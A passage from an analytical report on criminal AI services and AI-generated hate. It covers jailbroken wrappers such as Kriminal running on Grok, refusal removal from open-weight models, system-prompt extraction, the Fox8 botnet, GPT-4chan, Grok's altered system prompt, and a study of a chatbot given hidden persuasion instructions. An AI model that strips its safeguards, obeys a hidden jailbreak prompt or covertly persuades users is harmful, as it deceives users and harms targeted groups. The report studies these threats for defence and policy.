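Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* reports that by the end of 2025 the criminal AI market had consolidated around sellers of jailbroken access to commercial models, although these sellers claimed to offer something independent. Kriminal, a service that fits this description, runs on the ordinary web, where Google indexes it, and takes payment in cryptocurrency. Its sellers advertise a model without filters or guardrails that is "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API" (an API lets one program use another).

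ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* contradicts that claim. ThreatDown, the business security arm of the software company Malwarebytes, published the research on 19 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026). Its researchers began with the code that Kriminal's website sends to visitors' browsers. The code lists suppliers, with the billing page for each, and describes Grok as the main engine for all chats.

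The researchers then told the service to drop its persona and name the underlying model, and it answered that it was Grok 4. It also reproduced its system prompt, which instructs the model to disregard its restrictions.

ThreatDown calls such answers "suggestive, not evidence", because an operator can make a service say anything. That caution is sensible, but these operators had a reason to make the service deny using Grok, since they advertise that it doesn't. Its answer about which search engine it used also matched the code. The service's answers and the code disagree about the version, as the code lists Grok 3 models. The operators may have upgraded without changing the list, or the model may have misidentified its version. The evidence is stronger for the provider than for the exact model.

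The evidence that Kriminal uses Anthropic's Claude is weaker. Kriminal's code lists Claude as an option for long documents but does not show how the operators obtained access, and Claude is not among the suppliers listed with billing pages. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) notes that the service's own answers confirmed the use of Grok but not Claude. The option could reflect a working connection, a planned one or a false claim. ThreatDown states as fact that Claude handles the long documents, but its evidence does not establish this.

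Kriminal has a limited free version and four subscriptions. The last column is a simple division, assuming that customers use their whole allowance.

| Monthly price | Messages per month, approximately | Cost per message |
|---|---|---|
| $12.99 | 200 | 6.5 cents |
| $34.99 | 600 | 5.8 cents |
| $59.99 | 1,200 | 5.0 cents |
| $99 | 1,800 | 5.5 cents |

The most expensive subscription adds four personas, for tracing money, developing exploits, analysing documents and inventing identities. The operators need several legitimate companies, including hosting, search and payment firms, and each knows only about its own part. ThreatDown argues that this makes Kriminal resilient, because nobody can shut it down by seizing one server. It may be less resilient than that, because the operators would have to move the main engine to another model if xAI cut off their access. A similar dependence ended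 three services at once when OpenAI retired the Davinci models.

### Luciferus

Luciferus, a subscription service that appeared on a hacking forum in August 2026, seems designed to avoid that weakness. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Sophos investigated the service and could not verify the seller's claim to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos thinks, with low confidence, that Luciferus runs on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

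If Sophos is right, Alibaba cannot fix the model or cut off access to it. Sophos considers this kind of service more stable than a jailbroken ChatGPT or Claude, which becomes useless once the provider fixes the weakness. The seller also advertises a private version trained on the buyer's data. This version would be more useful than a general chatbot to someone who wanted abuse in the style of a particular movement, but there is no evidence that anyone has bought it for this.

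Sophos asked the cheapest version of Luciferus for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely. It replied with source code and an explanation in Russian. The researchers did not run the code, so they showed that Luciferus will accept such a request, not that it can write a working program. The Malla study found the same difference between one service that answered every request for code and another whose code compiled.

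The service's price is also uncertain. Its forum advertisement lists subscriptions at $35, $55 and $75 a month, while its website lists them under different names at $22, $34.75 and $47.14. Sophos noted the difference but had no explanation for it.

### Companies that sell models without refusals openly

Some companies sell access to models without safeguards under their own names. CPO Magazine describes Venice.ai, which keeps some guardrails in its free version and removes the restrictions for $18 a month. The service also became popular with criminals, perhaps because a reputable brand is less likely to take their money and disappear.

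Abliteration, a company in Palo Alto, California, is named after a technique for removing refusals from a model's weights. *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'* (Wright, 2026) reports that its main model is a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In October 2026, the company added a cheaper model based on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It says its products are for red teaming and for "defenders", meaning people who protect computer systems, and argues that other models refuse to do this work.

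The justification has some merit. A security team has to carry out an attack to know whether it would work on the team's own network, and a model that refuses is no help. A social network's moderation team could make a similar case, because it needs hateful examples to test its filters, much as ToxiGen used them to improve detectors.

But the same model is just as useful to attackers, and Abliteration's safeguards against them appear weak. In a test by the news site TechCrunch, the company's AI complied with requests for code to steal browser passwords and for help cultivating a dangerous pathogen. The company also advertises that it keeps neither requests nor answers. Honest customers have good reasons to want that privacy, since a security team's requests could reveal its employer's weaknesses, but it also rules out most of the account monitoring that could distinguish a moderation team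 from a harasser.

Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's refusals itself in September 2026 and found that the altered model complied in every test of dubious requests. It concluded that states and other groups would probably use such models to cause harm. Anthropic sells hosted models that compete with Z.ai's, so it benefits from doubts about open-weight ones. Still, its result matches AISI's finding that basic techniques remove these refusals.

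People who can run a model themselves don't need to pay Abliteration. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports more than 11,000 uncensored models, found by starting with a small set of known examples and following the links between models and training data. Some had over a million downloads. ThreatDown counted 6,644 models advertised as free of guardrails on the sharing platform Hugging Face, with more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. The two counts differ partly because ThreatDown included only models advertised as free of guardrails. Downloads don't measure the number of users, since one developer's software may download the same model many times.

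The main cases compare as follows. The entries for Storm-2139 are Microsoft's allegations.

| Service | Underlying model | How the sellers obtained access | Safeguard defeated | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WolfGPT and Evil-GPT | OpenAI's Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 | OpenAI's API | Hardly any; the models rarely refused | Malware and phishing |
| EscapeGPT | Probably GPT-3.5 | OpenAI's API | Refusal, with a jailbreak | Malware and phishing |
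| Storm-2139 | DALL-E and other companies' models | Customers' stolen keys | Content filters and account monitoring | Sexual images of celebrities |
| Kriminal | Grok, with others for some tasks | Paid access; unexplained for Claude | Refusal, with a jailbreak in the system prompt | Fraud and hacking |
| Luciferus | Possibly Qwen | Probably a download | Refusal; the seller controls the outer layers | Malware |
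| Abliteration | GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Download | Refusal, removed from the weights | Security testing, according to the company |

### Whom to believe

Almost everyone who describes this market has a commercial interest in it, and the sellers exaggerate most obviously. Kriminal's website claims more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. ThreatDown could not verify these figures, but even if true, they amount to about eight messages per user, which looks more like curiosity than an established industry. Any seller's claim to have trained a new model is also doubtful, because few criminals have the necessary expertise, data and computing power. ReliaQuest, another security company, found a forum user explaining this to other members, and says that forums now discuss purpose-built criminal models less often.

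Security companies have a milder version of the same problem, since alarming news helps them find customers. ThreatDown, which sells a service that detects and responds to attacks, calls Kriminal one of the most popular criminal AI tools and ends its analysis by warning that readers have six months to prepare for AI-driven attacks. The company's interests matter little to its finding about Grok, which rests on code that other researchers could examine, but the six-month deadline is a forecast and deserves more suspicion.

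Security companies also publish findings that make the market look less threatening. After the excitement over WormGPT in 2023, Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* reported that many forum users were sceptical of such tools. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) says that criminals mostly use AI to speed up routine work, such as drafting phishing messages, and have not made the expected move to fully autonomous hacking systems. These findings are somewhat more persuasive because they go against the companies' interest in selling protection from the newest threat.

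### Why there are few examples of hate speech services

The listings in the Malla study advertised malicious code 14 times, phishing emails and phishing websites ten times each, and misinformation three times. None had hate speech as a category. MessiahGPT, which the security company Trellix described in August 2026, follows the same pattern. According to *'MessiahGPT' AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026), its sellers offer it for malware, phishing and exploiting data breaches.

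A few cases come closer to hate speech, though none is a service built to mass-produce it. The images in the Storm-2139 complaint were sexual, but Microsoft also calls them misogynist, and many definitions of hate speech cover attacks on people because of their sex. Kriminal's paid subscriptions include a "conspiracy" mode. *DIG AI* (Underhill, 2026) links an uncensored dark-web tool with extremism as well as cybercrime.

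One explanation is that researchers weren't looking for such services. In the Malla study, Lin and colleagues searched markets for malicious code and related products. They included a free chatbot only if it could help with malware or phishing, so they would have excluded one that wrote only racist posts. Security companies don't look for such services either, because their customers pay them to stop break-ins, not harassment. Also, six of the 14 services in the study claimed to do anything a customer asked, so their sellers had no need to list hate speech separately.

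There may also be little demand for a paid service. At five cents a message, 10,000 abusive posts from Kriminal would cost about $500, or $25 if each message produced 20 posts. An organised campaign could afford that, but an uncensored model from Hugging Face is free to download and writes abuse well enough. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* lists hate speech among these models' possible outputs, but its examples of the applications people built with them are sexual role-play, child sexual abuse material and malicious code. People who can get help from like-minded strangers, as the far-right users in Molas and Lopes's study did, also have less reason to buy it from a criminal.

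The clearest example of a service designed to express extremist views was a public product, not a criminal one. In January 2024 Gab, an American social network popular with the far right, launched a platform with nearly 100 chatbots, including one that played Adolf Hitler. WIRED reported the following month that several of them questioned whether the Holocaust had happened. Users had got the default chatbot to reveal its system prompt, which instructed it to believe that accounts of the Holocaust were exaggerated. Gab was openly offering these views, so it had no need to hide a jailbreak from its customers. WIRED's report covered the chatbots' answers to individual users and did not show whether anyone was using them to produce posts in bulk.

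## Hate campaigns and AI-written content observed online

Unlike Gab's chatbots, which answered people who came to them, a hate campaign has to reach people who never asked for it. That requires accounts, a way to post from them and a platform that shows the posts to others. Automated hate speech has appeared in large volume outside the laboratory at least once, in 2022, when a researcher produced it as what he called a prank and then published a video about it. Since then, investigators have instead mostly found automated accounts with commercial or political aims, and hateful videos that people made with AI and posted under their own usernames.

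### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a YouTube channel, built a language model to imitate /pol/, a 4chan message board where anonymous users often post racist, antisemitic and misogynist views. He started with GPT-J, a freely available model that had no safety training to override, and fine-tuned it on an existing collection of the board's posts. Fortune (2022) reports that the collection held 134.5 million posts from three and a half years.

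Kilcher called the result GPT-4chan and connected it to bots that posted on the board as if they were people. According to The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, the bots wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, including 15,000 in one 24-hour period. Engadget's *AI trained on 4chan's most hateful board is just as toxic* reports that there were ten bots, so each posted about once a minute during that period. It also reports Kilcher's claim that they wrote more than a tenth of the board's posts that day.

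Kilcher's bots posted so often that users noticed somebody, apparently in the Seychelles, posting in every thread. Some readers took the bots for people. *Automated Trolling*, an account of the episode, describes how users also had to rule out government agents, whom they regard as a constant threat. After a few days, users worked out that the posts came from bots. Kilcher then adjusted the bots and redeployed them.

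Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, said that no ethics board would have approved the experiment. Kilcher replied that nobody had named a concrete harm, and that bots and foul language were normal on /pol/. He may be right that 30,000 more posts made little difference there, though nobody measured the effect. His decision to publish the model is harder to defend. People downloaded it more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face removed it, and several posted copies elsewhere.

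Kilcher did not publish the code for the bots. He argued that most websites require logins, which would have prevented his way of posting, and said that even 4chan had blocked him. If so, getting abusive text onto a platform was already harder than generating it in 2022.

### Fox8

The operator of the Fox8 network got past that obstacle on Twitter but did not check what the accounts were posting. At the time, ChatGPT often began its refusals with a stock phrase identifying itself as an AI language model. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched for that phrase in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of the accounts by hand. About three-quarters probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers, but several of the others repeatedly linked to the same three websites, which posed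 as news outlets and urged visitors to install suspicious software. By following those links, Yang and Menczer found 1,140 accounts.

The Fox8 accounts used stolen selfies, followed one another and replied to one another's tweets. They mostly promoted cryptocurrency and had posted about 170,000 tweets in total, estimated from the average per account. An average account had 74 followers, about 14 of them other Fox8 accounts, so few real people are likely to have seen a typical tweet.

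Yang and Menczer found 1,205 recent tweets in which the accounts revealed their use of ChatGPT. In 980 of these, or 81%, ChatGPT was declining to write something harmful, hateful or negative, so the account posted a polite apology instead of the insult its operator wanted. Yang and Menczer warn against concluding that the network existed mainly to spread abuse, because harmful requests are the ones most likely to produce a refusal. The tweets are good evidence that somebody tried to automate hostile replies, but they don't show how often ChatGPT complied, or how many of the requests were for hate speech rather than ordinary rudeness.

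The refusals therefore stopped some of the abuse and accidentally exposed the network. An operator could have avoided posting the model's apologies by using a simple keyword filter or an uncensored model, which would not have refused.

### Images and video on large platforms

The most detailed recent collection of AI-made hate is *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026), by CyberWell, a non-profit that monitors antisemitism online. Analysts verified 307 posts that appeared on five platforms between January 2025 and February 2026, which they found with automated tools, keyword searches and manual review. The posts had about 30.3 million views and 2.8 million likes, comments and shares. Nearly all dated from June 2025 or later, when video generators had improved and Israel's 12-day war with Iran had become a subject for such posts.

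A few creators drew much of the audience. One Instagram account, which posted fake news broadcasts, supplied 5.5% of the posts and received 18.6% of the views. Its roughly 17 posts averaged about 330,000 views each, compared with about 85,000 for the other posts. One person's song celebrating violence against Jews spread across all the major platforms and made up a significant share of the collection. AI made this material easier to produce, but other users did much of the distributing.

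CyberWell also checked which posts the platforms had removed. The numbers of posts below follow from its percentages.

| Platform | Posts found | Posts removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 110 | 97 | 88% |
| Instagram and Facebook | 115 | 77 | 67% |
| YouTube | 57 | 16 | 28% |
| X | 25 | 5 | 20% |

The figure for X is based on only 25 posts. The other figures may overstate how often the platforms remove such posts, because CyberWell is a trusted flagger for TikTok, YouTube and Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, and it had asked the platforms to remove the song. Posts that nobody reports probably stay up more often. Removal can also come too late to have much effect. The platforms removed 87% of the posts that promoted or justified violence, but many had already reached a large audience.

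The analysts searched specifically for antisemitic posts, so their count of 307 can't be turned into a rate. They also recognised AI-made material partly by watermarks, platform labels and visibly synthetic pictures, which plain text lacks. A network could have posted short AI-written abuse throughout the 14 months without appearing in the collection, so the dominance of video in CyberWell's data partly reflects what analysts can recognise.

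Lempkowicz (2026) reports in *Antisemitic content nearly seven times more likely to go viral* that the Antisemitism Research Center sampled 1,960 videos from Instagram accounts that post clips and judged 92 of them (4.7%) antisemitic. These videos were nearly seven times more likely than others to be among an account's most viewed. The sample covers only clip accounts, not Instagram as a whole, and the 4.7% includes videos made without AI.

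Instagram's recommendations may help explain the large audiences. For Nexus Project's *A Guide To Antisemitism On The New Instagram* (2026), published in November, researchers opened a new account, searched for "synagogue" and watched a few of the suggested videos. The first, an AI video of a rabbi welcoming the Antichrist, had more than a million views, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Instagram’s Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds*. In less than an hour, antisemitic posts filled nearly the whole feed. Meta said the research contained inaccuracies and misrepresentations. Harrison Dupré then ran her own test for *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account*. She did not like or follow anything, but antisemitic posts began to appear in her main feed within 20 minutes.

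Both tests involved opening hateful posts, which recommendation systems treat as a sign of interest. The tests show how quickly Instagram can respond to that interest, but provide little evidence about what an average user sees. Nexus Project dates the problem to January 2025, when Meta ended most of its proactive removal of hateful posts, but a test run in 2026 can't confirm this without an earlier feed for comparison.

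Money is a motive for some of this material. Nexus Project found creators who used popular antisemitic posts to sell things. In Digital Hate Review in September 2026, Makhortykh and Kuznetsova describe a wave of AI-made pictures of Nazi concentration camps in summer 2025, apparently made to collect payments that platforms offer for popular posts. Those pictures distorted history, which is different from inciting hatred, but the platforms would pay for popular posts of either kind.

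*Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a study of machine-written text on Reddit, notes that few researchers have estimated how much of this text there is on social media. It cites estimates of about 40% for articles on Medium and Quora and over 5% for new English Wikipedia articles, but these come from detectors and cover all kinds of text. There seems to be no comparable estimate for hateful text.

There also seems to be no good survey of how many people have received AI-made abuse. Such a survey would be hard to run, since recipients usually can't tell whether a machine wrote a hateful message, as the ToxiGen raters' mistakes suggest.

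### Political operations and the attention they get

Unlike outside researchers, AI providers can match a post on a social network to the request that produced it. They have mostly reported political deception, in which somebody hides who is speaking or invents facts. This differs from hate content, because a false news story about a government need not attack anyone for a protected characteristic, and the creators in CyberWell's collection often put their usernames on openly hateful videos to get credit. The reported operations are still the best evidence of what happens to AI-written posts after they are published.

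OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user connected with the Russian network Rybar who asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single request. Six appeared on X, each from a different account. The most viewed was posted by an account with over 600,000 followers and got more than 150,000 views, while the least viewed was posted by an account with 827 followers and got 57. Because the same model wrote all six tweets on the same instructions, the difference suggests that an audience matters far more than the ability to write more posts, though six tweets are too few to establish this.

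In a second case in that report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the campaign went ahead without its help. About two weeks later, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign did badly. None of the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views, and its most popular picture on the art site Pixiv had 108. The user reported that platforms took down almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days.

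OpenAI reported two more operations on 8 October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. In the first, Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI placed this operation in Category 5 of a six-step impact scale, the highest rating it had given to an operation it disrupted. Yet the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that much of the centre's published work appeared to be original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians. The operators also used ChatGPT to fabricate supposedly leaked documents, and some of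 their claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

The operators of the Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets. They also used ChatGPT to write social media comments in bulk, but these appeared to attract little attention, as Antoniuk reports. Unlike comments from unknown accounts, articles accepted by an editor reach an outlet's existing readers.

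Reports to superiors are poor evidence of success, because the people writing them want to look effective. OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish. Still, the pattern across these operations is fairly consistent. Posts did well when they came through an established account, a publication or a real organisation, while machine-written posts from new accounts mostly got little attention.

Models can help post content as well as write it. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants and asked ChatGPT for code to log in and manage interactions on several platforms. Kilcher kept his own posting code private. A request for login code also contains little that would lead a model to refuse it.

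### When the operator gives the instructions

Grok's extremist posts in 2025 reached a large audience without any such added systems. The chatbot answers users publicly on X, and on 14 May 2025 it began bringing up a supposed genocide of white people in South Africa in replies about baseball, Medicaid and the new pope. xAI blamed an unauthorised modification by a rogue employee. Talking Points Memo's *Grok’s ‘White Genocide’ Responses Show How Generative AI Can Be Weaponized*, by a group of computer scientists, attributes the replies to a change in the system prompt. The exact wording is unknown, but independent researchers got similar replies by adding an instruction to treat the claims as true. The same year, Grok briefly called itself "MechaHitler" in some outputs.

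In May, the person who changed the system prompt had legitimate access, so nobody had to bypass the provider's safeguards from outside. Account monitoring would not have helped, since no customer had misbehaved. A single altered instruction changed what a well-known account said to everyone who wrote to it, whereas the Fox8 operator needed 1,140 accounts to reach a small audience. The remedies have more to do with who inside a company may edit the instructions and who checks the edits.

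People noticed the May replies at once because they were so out of place. A company that wanted to influence its users would presumably be more careful.

### What covert persuasion achieved

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the careful version. They built a chatbot service with the usual features and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who first used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. Then they divided the participants at random into three groups for eight weeks:

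- One group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally.
- A second group used an ordinary chatbot.
- The third group also used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. If opinion is treated as a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the effects were about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point estimate is −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, so the true effect of the covert argument on votes could be zero.

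The covert chatbot had few opportunities to comment on basic income. Participants were expected to have at least ten conversations a week, but over the whole eight weeks they averaged only two or three that mentioned basic income, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to make it come up more often. But lack of exposure doesn't fully explain why the covert chatbot had a smaller effect than the open conversation. If the effect fell entirely on the 60% who encountered the subject, their average effect would be 0.034 / 0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert chatbot was also allowed only passing remarks on the subject.

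The researchers measured the 21 points immediately after the conversation, and the figure might have been smaller a month later. In a side experiment, participants paid to discuss social media with a biased chatbot moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later the effect had fallen to 0.101.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger, since a chatbot can't force people into a debate. That seems right for the case they studied. A hateful Instagram post differs because it makes its argument openly and can reach people who never raised the subject. Velez and colleagues also chose basic income partly because most people have weak opinions about it. Hatred of a minority is seldom so weakly held, and neither the 1 nor the 21 applies to it.

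### Harm to the people under attack

Opinion change is a poor measure of abuse, because an abuser doesn't need to convince anyone. Suppose a town councillor receives 400 machine-written messages telling her to go back to a country she has never lived in. Nobody else reads them, but she stops holding public meetings. An experiment that measured attitudes would find no effect, because her opinions and those of everyone else in the town are unchanged.

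View counts have a similar weakness. The Rybar tweet that only 57 people saw failed as propaganda, but a threat with equally few views achieves its purpose if the person it names sees it.

OpenAI's February report contains the closest evidence on intimidation. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement described more than 100 tactics for pressuring and silencing critics, including trolling dissidents' posts, targeting their mental health and involving their families. One group of operators reportedly spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for Jie Lijian, a living dissident. Another prompt described a website that published personal information about more than 20 people. Operators said they had posted abusive replies to a critic called Hui Bo, provoked him into arguing back and then filed thousands of complaints about his answers.

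OpenAI could confirm parts of this. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported the false obituaries in 2023, and X had restricted Hui's account by November 2025, though OpenAI could not establish that the complaints were the reason. AI's contribution is much less clear. The user mentioned models that the operation ran on its own computers, including DeepSeek and Qwen, but also hundreds of human staff. None of the posts OpenAI found appeared to come from OpenAI's models. The targets were chosen for their politics, so much of this falls outside the usual definitions of hate speech, but the same methods would work against religious figures such as rabbis or imams.

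Abuse can punish people for speaking out even when it isn't automated. After Oakden-Rayner criticised GPT-4chan, she received transphobic and other hateful messages, which she publicly described as a consequence of speaking out. Kilcher condemned the messages.

No research appears to separate the effect of AI from the effect of abuse in general. Such a study would have to follow likely targets, such as local politicians or journalists from minorities, and record how much abuse they received, how much of it was automated, and whether they posted less, moved house or left their jobs. Researchers could ask about most of this in a survey, but they would need the platforms' help to find out which messages came from automated accounts.

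### How much goes unseen

Yang and Menczer call Fox8 "likely the tip of the iceberg", because other operators may be more careful. The way investigators found the other cases supports this view. Kilcher announced what he had done, CyberWell's analysts relied partly on watermarks and labels, and OpenAI can examine requests only from people who use its services. A competent operator who ran an altered open-weight model instead of renting one from the underground services would leave none of these traces.

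There may also be few undetected campaigns. People already write a great deal of hate speech without being paid, and if campaigns lack attention rather than text, using AI to produce more text won't help them much. The evidence isn't enough to show which explanation is right, because outside observers can't distinguish a well-hidden campaign from one that doesn't exist.

Yang and Menczer also tried to look beyond the network they had found. They ran a text detector on 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts, and it marked 815 of them as automated. When they examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, only a few looked suspicious; some had scored highly because they had posted little more than "thank you" or "amen". Twitter then ended researchers' free access to its data, and Yang and Menczer thought it might become impossible even to repeat their study. Nobody outside the platforms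 knows how many such automated accounts there are, though the platforms hold login records and deleted posts that would allow a better estimate.

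## How the law classifies the risk

Under the EU's AI Act, adding a system to a model does not raise the model's own risk class. The addition can create an AI system in a higher class, and its builder usually takes on the extra duties. Since December 2026 there has been one exception, under which other people's misuse involving sexual images can put the original provider's product in the prohibited class. Hate speech has no equivalent exception, and a service that mass-produces abuse usually stays in one of the Act's lower classes.

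### Systems and models

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems and AI models separately. The European Commission explains in its FAQ that a model is a component, which becomes a system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on GPT models.

Systems fall into four tiers.

| Tier | What puts a system there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | A practice listed in Article 5, such as some kinds of social scoring | A ban |
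| High risk | Under Article 6, a safety role in certain regulated products (Annex I) or a listed use in a sensitive area (Annex III) | Risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and registration |
| Transparency risk | Talking to people or generating content | Telling people that they are dealing with AI, and marking the content |
| Minimal risk | Everything else | No duties |

For most systems, the risk tier depends on the intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The harm the system could do if misused has much less influence.

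The Act has a separate class of risk for models, called systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines this as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model.

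Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The annex presumes a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

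According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of these models have duties beyond those that apply to all general-purpose models. Article 55 requires them to test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

A wrapper service changes almost none of the factors considered under Article 51. It doesn't train the model further or give it new abilities. It could add users or tools, so a very popular wrapper might in theory help get a smaller model designated as posing systemic risk, but Kriminal's claimed 2,300 users would make no difference.

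If a model's safeguards are easy to remove, its provider may have to do more to meet its duties, although the model's class stays the same. Recital 110, part of the introductory text that helps courts interpret the Act, includes "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence systemic risk. It also names the dissemination of illegal, false or discriminatory content as a possible systemic risk. A provider whose model is already in the systemic-risk class should therefore consider wrapper services when it assesses that model.

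### ChatGPT and the "high-risk" label

The Commission lists chatbots under transparency risk. As a general chatbot, ChatGPT is not a high-risk system under the Act, though people often call it one. The models behind it are almost certainly in the systemic-risk class because of the computing power used to train them, and "systemic-risk" is easy to confuse with "high-risk". If an employer sets up ChatGPT to rank job applicants, that particular use is high-risk.

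Earlier drafts of the Act came closer to the popular belief. In December 2022 the Council, which represents EU governments, adopted a version that would have applied high-risk duties to any general-purpose system that people might use in a high-risk way. In early 2023 the press reported that the European Parliament wanted to treat generative AI as high-risk unless a person reviewed the output and someone was legally responsible for it.

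Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023) criticised both versions in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*. They pointed out that, under Parliament's plan, parents who used ChatGPT to write their daughter's party invitations and forgot to check the text would be using a high-risk system, while the operator of a hate campaign could avoid that classification by having someone glance at each post. The final Act contains neither rule.

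### A hate-speech wrapper under each rule

Suppose a company in Lyon openly sells the wrapper service from the invented case, which posts abuse of a religious minority from thousands of accounts.

Article 5 bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The techniques must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Thousands of fake neighbours are clearly deceptive, so the ban might apply if their posts persuaded real residents to attack a mosque. Most hate speech doesn't harm people by tricking them. The councillor who stops holding public meetings because of the abuse has been harmed, but nobody tricked her into stopping. Article 5 also bans systems that distort behaviour by exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, but that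 list doesn't include religion or ethnicity.

The eight areas in Annex III are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. The annex doesn't mention hate speech or social media, but the last area includes systems intended to influence an election or how people vote. If the Lyon company advertised its service as a way to turn voters against a Muslim candidate for mayor, the service would probably be high-risk because of its intended effect on the election rather than the abuse.

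The remaining tier is transparency, where Article 50 requires the company to mark its text as AI-generated in a form that software can read. The company presumably won't comply, since the marks would help platforms find the posts. Hacker and colleagues expected malicious users to ignore duties like this, but thought authorities could at least fine them, much as Al Capone was tried for tax evasion. Fines for most breaches by companies are capped at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

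The company is a provider because it sells an AI system under its own name. It is not the provider of a high-risk system, which would have far more duties. According to the European Commission's summary, *Article 25*, an outsider becomes the provider of a high-risk system if they rebrand a system, substantially modify it or change its purpose, and the result is high-risk. ChatGPT isn't high-risk, so renaming it doesn't trigger the rule. A customer who bought a general abuse service and used it for an election campaign could trigger the rule and become the provider of a high-risk system.

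When this happens, the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system. It normally has to give the new provider documents and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

Some supplementary systems fall outside the Act. A program that only copies finished text to a thousand accounts may not count as an AI system, because it infers nothing from its input. A person who uses the Lyon service as a hobby has no duties as a deployer (the Act's word for someone who uses an AI system), because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

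The campaign is still illegal. In 2008 EU governments agreed to criminalise public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. The resulting laws apply to the people responsible for the posts, whatever software they used.

### Removing safeguards from a downloaded model

Someone who fine-tunes a model changes the model itself and could, in principle, become its provider. *General-purpose AI models*, by the international law firm CMS, cites the Commission's guidance of 18 July 2025 on when this happens. The modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

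Removing refusals falls far below that. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens of training text. These figures are invented but realistic for a large open-weight model:

| | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 400 billion | 12.5 trillion | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| One third of that | | | 10²⁵ |
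| Fine-tuning to remove refusals | 400 billion | 10 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |

The fine-tuning in the table uses about 1/400,000 of the computing power needed to meet the threshold. The modifier would have to train on more than 4 trillion tokens to reach it. Techniques that edit the weights directly may need even less computing power than the fine-tuning, and a wrapper service that leaves the weights unchanged involves no training.

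Computing power is a reasonable measure of how much someone has added to a model's abilities, but a poor measure of how much protection they have removed. The guidance also refers to a significant change in systemic risk, not only in capability, and its one-third test is only indicative. A regulator could argue that removing every refusal from a very capable model makes the modifier a provider, even if it took little computing. For now, a company like Abliteration probably counts as the provider of its own service but not of the altered model.

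The original provider keeps its duties for the version it released. If that version is in the systemic-risk class, publishing the weights does not exempt the provider from Article 55, and its risk assessment should cover the risk that others will strip the safeguards.

### What the Code of Practice adds

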